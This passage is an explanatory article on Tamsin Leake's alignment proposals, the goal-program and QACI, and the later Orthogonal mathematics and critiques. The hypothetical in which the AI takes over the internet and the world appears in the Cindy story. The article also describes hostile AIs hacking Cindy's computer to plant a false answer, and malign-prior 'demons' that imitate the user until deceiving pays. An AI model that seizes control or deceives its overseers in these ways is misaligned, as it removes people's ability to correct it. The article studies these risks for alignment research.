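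She may be right that it is easier. But her defence relies on the chosen people being good, and the reader's complaint would apply even if they were, because a benevolent group can still be wrong about what a stranger wants and the stranger cannot refuse. Kosoy's own alignment plan, PreDCA, raises a milder form of this worry. Soto argues that even if the AI learned that its users want to leave the big decisions to future generations, its design would still leave "an indelible fingerprint on the future". A goal-program would shape the future much more, since its rules can never change from outside. The designers could reduce the problem by giving everyone a vote inside P, but people would get that vote only after losing the Earth.

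### Hostile AI inside the seal

The reader who suggested infra-Bayesian physicalism also warned that the inhabitants of a virtual utopia might build an unaligned AI, which would consume the utopia. The reader thought preventing this sounded achievable for anyone able to write the utopia's program.

This has some merit because the designers of P choose its laws of nature. They could write the rule $f$ so that no process can change the part of the state that holds a person's mind without that person's permission. Nobody on the real Earth has such protection. But a hostile AI inside P could still talk to people and might persuade them to give permission. The designers could prohibit powerful AI altogether, but in several of Leake's outlines the inhabitants are there to solve alignment, which may require them to build powerful AI.

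Competition would be less of a problem, at least at first. A hundred researchers alone on a campus would have no rivals to rush them. Leake claims the same advantage for the people reflecting in QACI. But if P contained the whole population of the Earth, the researchers would have rivals who wanted to build AI first.

Time makes even a small risk serious. Suppose the chance that someone in P creates a hostile AI is only 0.1% per century. Over a million years, the chance of avoiding it is

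$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00005,$$

or about one in 22,000. To last that long, P has to become safer as it goes on, for example because its inhabitants solve alignment early and use the solution to guard against later attempts. If they fail, the outer AI will keep running P after the hostile AI has taken over.

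## From the goal-program to QACI, October 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, about two months after the goal-program posts, Leake proposed the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI (pronounced "quashy"), a way to base an AI's goal on a person's reflection without uploading anyone first. An AI with this goal tries to act on the answer a particular person would have given to a question they were never actually asked, rather than running a program for its own sake.

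### A day with Cindy

Leake explained the plan through a story about a user named Cindy, who understands the whole scheme. Cindy starts a program that collects a gigabyte of random data from her webcam and other sources, saves it and displays it on her screen. Leake calls this file the question. Cindy thinks for a day and sends back another file, the answer. The main AI starts only after that, and it improves itself until it is superintelligent.

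The AI's formal goal refers back to that day. Suppose the question file had instead contained the words "what should the utility function be?", followed by enough spaces to fill a gigabyte. The AI's goal is to maximize the utility function in the answer Cindy would then have sent back.

The random file identifies Cindy, much as a serial number identifies a banknote, but tells the AI nothing about her values. A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so there are $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible files, and nobody will produce the same one by accident. An AI that can find this file in the history of the world can also find the computer that held it and the person sitting there. Researchers at Orthogonal later argued that a string of bits is easier to define than a physical object such as a diamond, because the AI may revise its ideas about physics until the designers' definition of a diamond no longer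 fits anything. They are probably right, but the AI still has to work out which electrical charges in a memory chip count as those bits.

Once it has found Cindy, the AI can learn about her in any way it likes. In the story, it starts out knowing only that something called a human would have chosen its utility function. It guesses that this human would object to widespread destruction, so it acts carefully. It takes over the internet and then the world, turns large uninhabited areas into computing hardware and scans Cindy's brain. It can then predict her answer in detail.

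Cindy could hardly write down a good utility function in a day. But her answer can be a mathematical expression, and the expression can refer to what she would have answered to yet another question. Let QACI($q$) stand for whatever her answer to the question $q$ works out to. The first hypothetical Cindy might answer with QACI($q_1$), where $q_1$ contains her first ideas about the problem. The second Cindy begins the same day with those notes on her screen, improves them and answers with QACI($q_2$). This continues until some Cindy returns a utility function $U$:

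$$\mathrm{QACI}(q_0) = \mathrm{QACI}(q_1) = \cdots = \mathrm{QACI}(q_n) = U.$$

Each Cindy remembers only her life up to that morning, and everything else has to reach her through the notes. One reader doubted that she could solve alignment this way, but a gigabyte holds about a billion characters, and the notes can include software that each Cindy improves for the next. She can also split up the work, for example by asking for fifty chains that start from different prompts and another that reads all their results. This is close to HCH, except that Cindy designs the arrangement herself. Leake later stressed that the designers fix neither the length of the chain nor its shape. They could also start with a longer interval, or with several people working together.

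Some critics of formal goals objected that their own moral judgement depends on recognizing things they could never write as a formula. This is less of a problem for QACI because the designers' mathematics only has to identify Cindy, who can then use her own judgement. But somebody at the end of the chain still has to express that judgement as a utility function.

### From running a program to pursuing an answer

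Leake compared these hypothetical questions to the "bricks" of the goal-program, the parts she had hoped to build it from. Neither the questions nor the bricks solve alignment alone, but designers can use either to build a larger decision process.

She also credited Kosoy's PreDCA (short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance") as an inspiration. An AI following PreDCA looks for the agents that came before it and whose choices determined whether it would run. It picks out its user among them, infers the user's utility function mathematically and pursues it. Like PreDCA, QACI guards against manipulation by making the AI's goal depend on someone as they were before the AI started, because the AI can't change the past.

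Leake doubted that the mathematics of PreDCA would pick out the right part of the user's mind. A smoker who wants to quit, for example, has both a craving and a wish to be rid of it, and the formula might pick out the craving. Under QACI, the smoker can think about it and write down which one should count. But QACI relies much more heavily than PreDCA does on the user's ability to reach a good answer.

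In 2023 Leake grouped the goal-program, QACI, PreDCA and a few other proposals under the name "formal alignment". The approach is to design a formal goal that leads to good outcomes when an AI pursues it, then build an AI that pursues it. She likes this approach because such a goal is "eventually aligned", meaning that a sufficiently capable AI with this goal would do good things regardless of how the AI works inside. Each proposal needs what she calls true names, mathematical definitions that capture exactly the intended concept. The goal-program and QACI need different true names, as shown in the last row of this table.

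| | Goal-program | QACI |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does with the reflection | Runs it, as its final goal | Estimates its output and acts on that |
| Where the human comes from | Uploads or rough stand-ins that the designers supply, or people the program reconstructs | A real person, whom the AI can study after it starts |
| What protects the reflection from the AI | The program takes no input from the AI | The real day is over before the AI starts, and the AI can't change what would have happened |
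| What happens to the physical world | The AI turns it into computronium | It depends on the person's answer and on the AI's early guesses about it |
| What the designers must define | Running a program forwards | Finding a piece of data in a world and replacing it with another |

The last row is Leake's own comparison. Her original account of QACI mentions the goal-program only in the remark about bricks, so the idea that QACI repairs the older plan is an inference from comparing the two. The inference is reasonable, because QACI doesn't need an upload before the AI exists and it gives the Earth a chance of surviving. But under QACI the AI optimizes the real world according to Cindy's answer, so a mistake in that answer could ruin everything. A similar mistake inside a goal-program would affect only what the people inside did next.

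As in Christiano's construction, much depends on how good those early guesses are. Leake acknowledges that an eventually aligned AI may still do harm early on, and she hopes designers can prevent this by controlling the order in which it gains abilities. One reader worried instead that an AI this unsure of its goal might never act.

### Accidents in a long chain

One critic imagined that a truck might hit a Cindy millions of steps into the chain, so no answer would come back. Another Cindy might drop a coffee cup on her keyboard, and the AI would interpret the resulting gibberish as mathematics and maximize it.

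Even rare accidents add up, as does the risk of a hostile AI inside a goal-program. If each day has a 1-in-100,000 chance of ruining the chain, the chain has only about a 0.005% chance of surviving a million days.

Leake proposed giving 1,000 Cindys slightly different versions of each question and filtering out missing or garbled answers before the next step. If accidents are independent, even two Cindys would be enough. The chance of losing both on the same day would be one in ten billion, or about 0.01% over a million days. But if one accident in a hundred affects every Cindy at once, the chain would have about a 10% chance of failing no matter how many copies there were.

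All the Cindys live through the same day, so one accident could affect them all. A power cut on the hypothetical days is unlikely, because the real Cindy managed to send her answer. A persuasive bad idea is more worrying. The Cindys have the same brain, so an argument that misleads one of them will probably mislead most of them, and they will pass it on in their notes. Leake admitted she had no answer to this, except that it seemed unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising. The first Cindy also has to set up the whole system of copies and filters alone.

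### Who writes the answer

The same critic pointed out that small differences between the hypothetical days could grow. In some of them, a stranger might build a hostile AI before the day was over. That AI could realize it was in a simulation, break into Cindy's computer and send back an answer telling the real AI to make paperclips. Leake said she would have to hope this never happened, since an AI that could hack one Cindy could probably hack a thousand. The risk in a single day may be very small, but it depends on how advanced AI is on the day the designers choose. A longer interval would give Cindy more time to think, but it would also increase the chance that a hostile AI appears.

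An attacker could also lead the AI to the wrong Cindy. In a large enough universe, aliens might deliberately create the same gigabyte of data and put it in front of a fake Cindy whose answers served them. The enormous number of possible files doesn't protect against deliberate copying. Leake wasn't confident that her design would prevent this either, and suggested using cryptography to tie the answer to a unique signature.

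Even with no attacker, it is unclear what the AI should imagine when it supposes that the question was different. Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, asked Leake how she dealt with counterfactuals being under-defined. For example, the random data came partly from Cindy's webcam, so the AI would have to decide whether the light in her room would have been different too. And if the AI imagines a change to the file on the disk but not to the copy on the screen, the hypothetical Cindy will spend her day looking at the original random characters instead of the new question.

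Leake replied that the designers might define the counterfactual wrongly but wouldn't leave it undefined, because the mathematics would always give some result. This is true of a finished formula, but Demski was worried that the formula would be a bad one. He preferred an AI that stays uncertain about which counterfactuals to use and tries to reason about them as people would want it to. Leake thought accuracy would be enough and that building human intentions into this part of the AI would be difficult.

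### The people in the hypothetical days

If the AI predicts Cindy's answers by simulating her in enough detail, the simulated Cindys may be conscious. A thousand Cindys on each of a million days would have about 2.7 million years of experience in total, with each Cindy living for one day. Some alignment researchers call harm to minds inside a computation "mindcrime".

The critic who raised the problem suggested that the AI could save every Cindy to disk and let them all live in the utopia afterwards. Leake agreed, and added that the AI could instead compute them again later, because the process is deterministic. If she were the user, she would probably accept these "local deaths" for a better chance of saving the world. She can make that choice for herself, and Cindy knows what she is agreeing to, but a detailed simulation of Cindy's day would also include anyone she phoned or met, who never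 agreed to take part.

The AI may be able to avoid the problem, because its goal depends only on Cindy's answer, and it might be able to guess that roughly without simulating her. Leake also argued that a properly designed AI would care about its own computations as much as about the rest of the world, so if it was aligned, it would look after the people in them. But the AI runs the simulations to find out what Cindy values, so while they are running it has only its early guesses about how to treat the people inside.

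### Orthogonal and the later mathematics

In 2023 Leake founded Orthogonal, a non-profit based in Europe. In the announcement, *Orthogonal*, she named QACI as the group's main agenda and expected significant progress within "months to years". But she thought the plan would save fewer than half of possible worlds, perhaps fewer than a tenth.

She then worked with Julia Persson, also at Orthogonal, to write QACI out as mathematics. Leake and Persson describe a change to the question file with a pair of functions. In simplified form, one function splits a state of the world $w$ into the file $b$ and everything else, $\tau$. The other combines $\tau$ with a new file $b'$ to give the altered world $w'$:

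$$f(w) = (b, \tau), \qquad g(b', \tau) = w'.$$

Many pairs of functions can do this. The mathematics gives more weight to pairs that are simple and quick to compute, and to pairs whose altered worlds share more of their past with the original. This answers part of Demski's question by specifying how to construct the altered world, but it doesn't guarantee that the favoured pair will also change what Cindy sees on her screen.

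Leake and Persson protect against fake answers by giving each genuine answer a signature that people can compute but the AI can't. For example, people could produce the signature with a quantum computer and restrict the AI to ordinary computers. That restriction would be hard to enforce on an AI like the one in Cindy's story, which takes over the world.

In the 2023 version, the AI chooses a single action. Cindy's answer is a rule for scoring possible actions instead of a utility function over worlds. Readers had complained that an alignment plan should start working before the AI is superintelligent. Orthogonal's researchers replied that, with this change, a weaker AI might produce something modest but useful, such as written advice.

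The AI will never be certain that it has found the right answer, so it averages the scores from every candidate it considers, weighted by probability. Suppose it gives a 60% chance to one candidate for Cindy's answer and 40% to another. The first candidate scores a bold plan at 0.9 and a cautious plan at 0.8, while the second scores them at 0 and 0.8. The averages are 0.54 for the bold plan and 0.8 for the cautious one, so the AI chooses the cautious plan. It would have chosen the bold plan if it had used only the more likely candidate.

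Averaging helps only if the probabilities are sensible, and they depend on the AI's prior, the weight it gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. A common theoretical choice gives more weight to shorter programs. Some of these programs may contain demons, the same problem Leake saw in program searches. A demon could imitate Cindy perfectly until a false answer would help it most. Alignment researchers call a prior with this weakness malign.

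Leake's 2024 proposal, the epistemic state prior, tries to avoid the problem by modelling what the user believes. Let $P_u(h, \varphi)$ be the probability that the user gives to a statement $\varphi$ after a history $h$ of interactions with the AI. The AI assumes that the user's beliefs usually change slowly and are roughly consistent, so that for any other statement $\psi$

$$P_u(h, \varphi) \approx P_u(h, \varphi \wedge \psi) + P_u(h, \varphi \wedge \neg\psi).$$

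If the user is 95% sure that the Moon is smaller than the Earth and 95% sure that the Earth is smaller than the Sun, the AI can infer that they probably think the Moon is smaller than the Sun. It doesn't assume the user is perfectly consistent, because a perfectly consistent person would already know every provable theorem.

Leake hopes that under this prior the AI would give impostors less weight, because someone who pretends to be the user while waiting for a chance to strike should have more complicated beliefs than a sincere user. But she described much of the mathematics as a sketch, and noticed a possible flaw in it. The AI might need rules of inference to work out what else the user believes. If it favours simpler rules, this may be much the same as favouring shorter programs, and the original problem could return. Leake still considers this proposal better than QACI2, an intermediate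 version that would have identified the user as whatever was interacting with the AI's computer.

The work has stayed small. The QACI entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) names Leake and Persson and reports $55,000 in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024. The only output it lists for 2024 is the epistemic state prior. The review found no critiques, but each entry received only about an hour of work, and readers had already posted serious objections under Leake's posts.

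A year later, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* had no entry for QACI in its theory section, although it listed Kosoy's research programme as active. Leake and Orthogonal did not appear in that section or in the closing lists of quiet and inactive groups. Arb Research warns that such omissions are not strong evidence about a researcher's relevance.

In March 2026 Leake still named QACI as the foremost agenda on Orthogonal's donation page, but the text largely repeated the 2023 announcement. In April 2026 Leake's newest post on LessWrong was still the one on the epistemic state prior. This doesn't prove that the work has stopped, because according to *the QACI alignment plan*, Orthogonal publishes its QACI research mainly on its own website.
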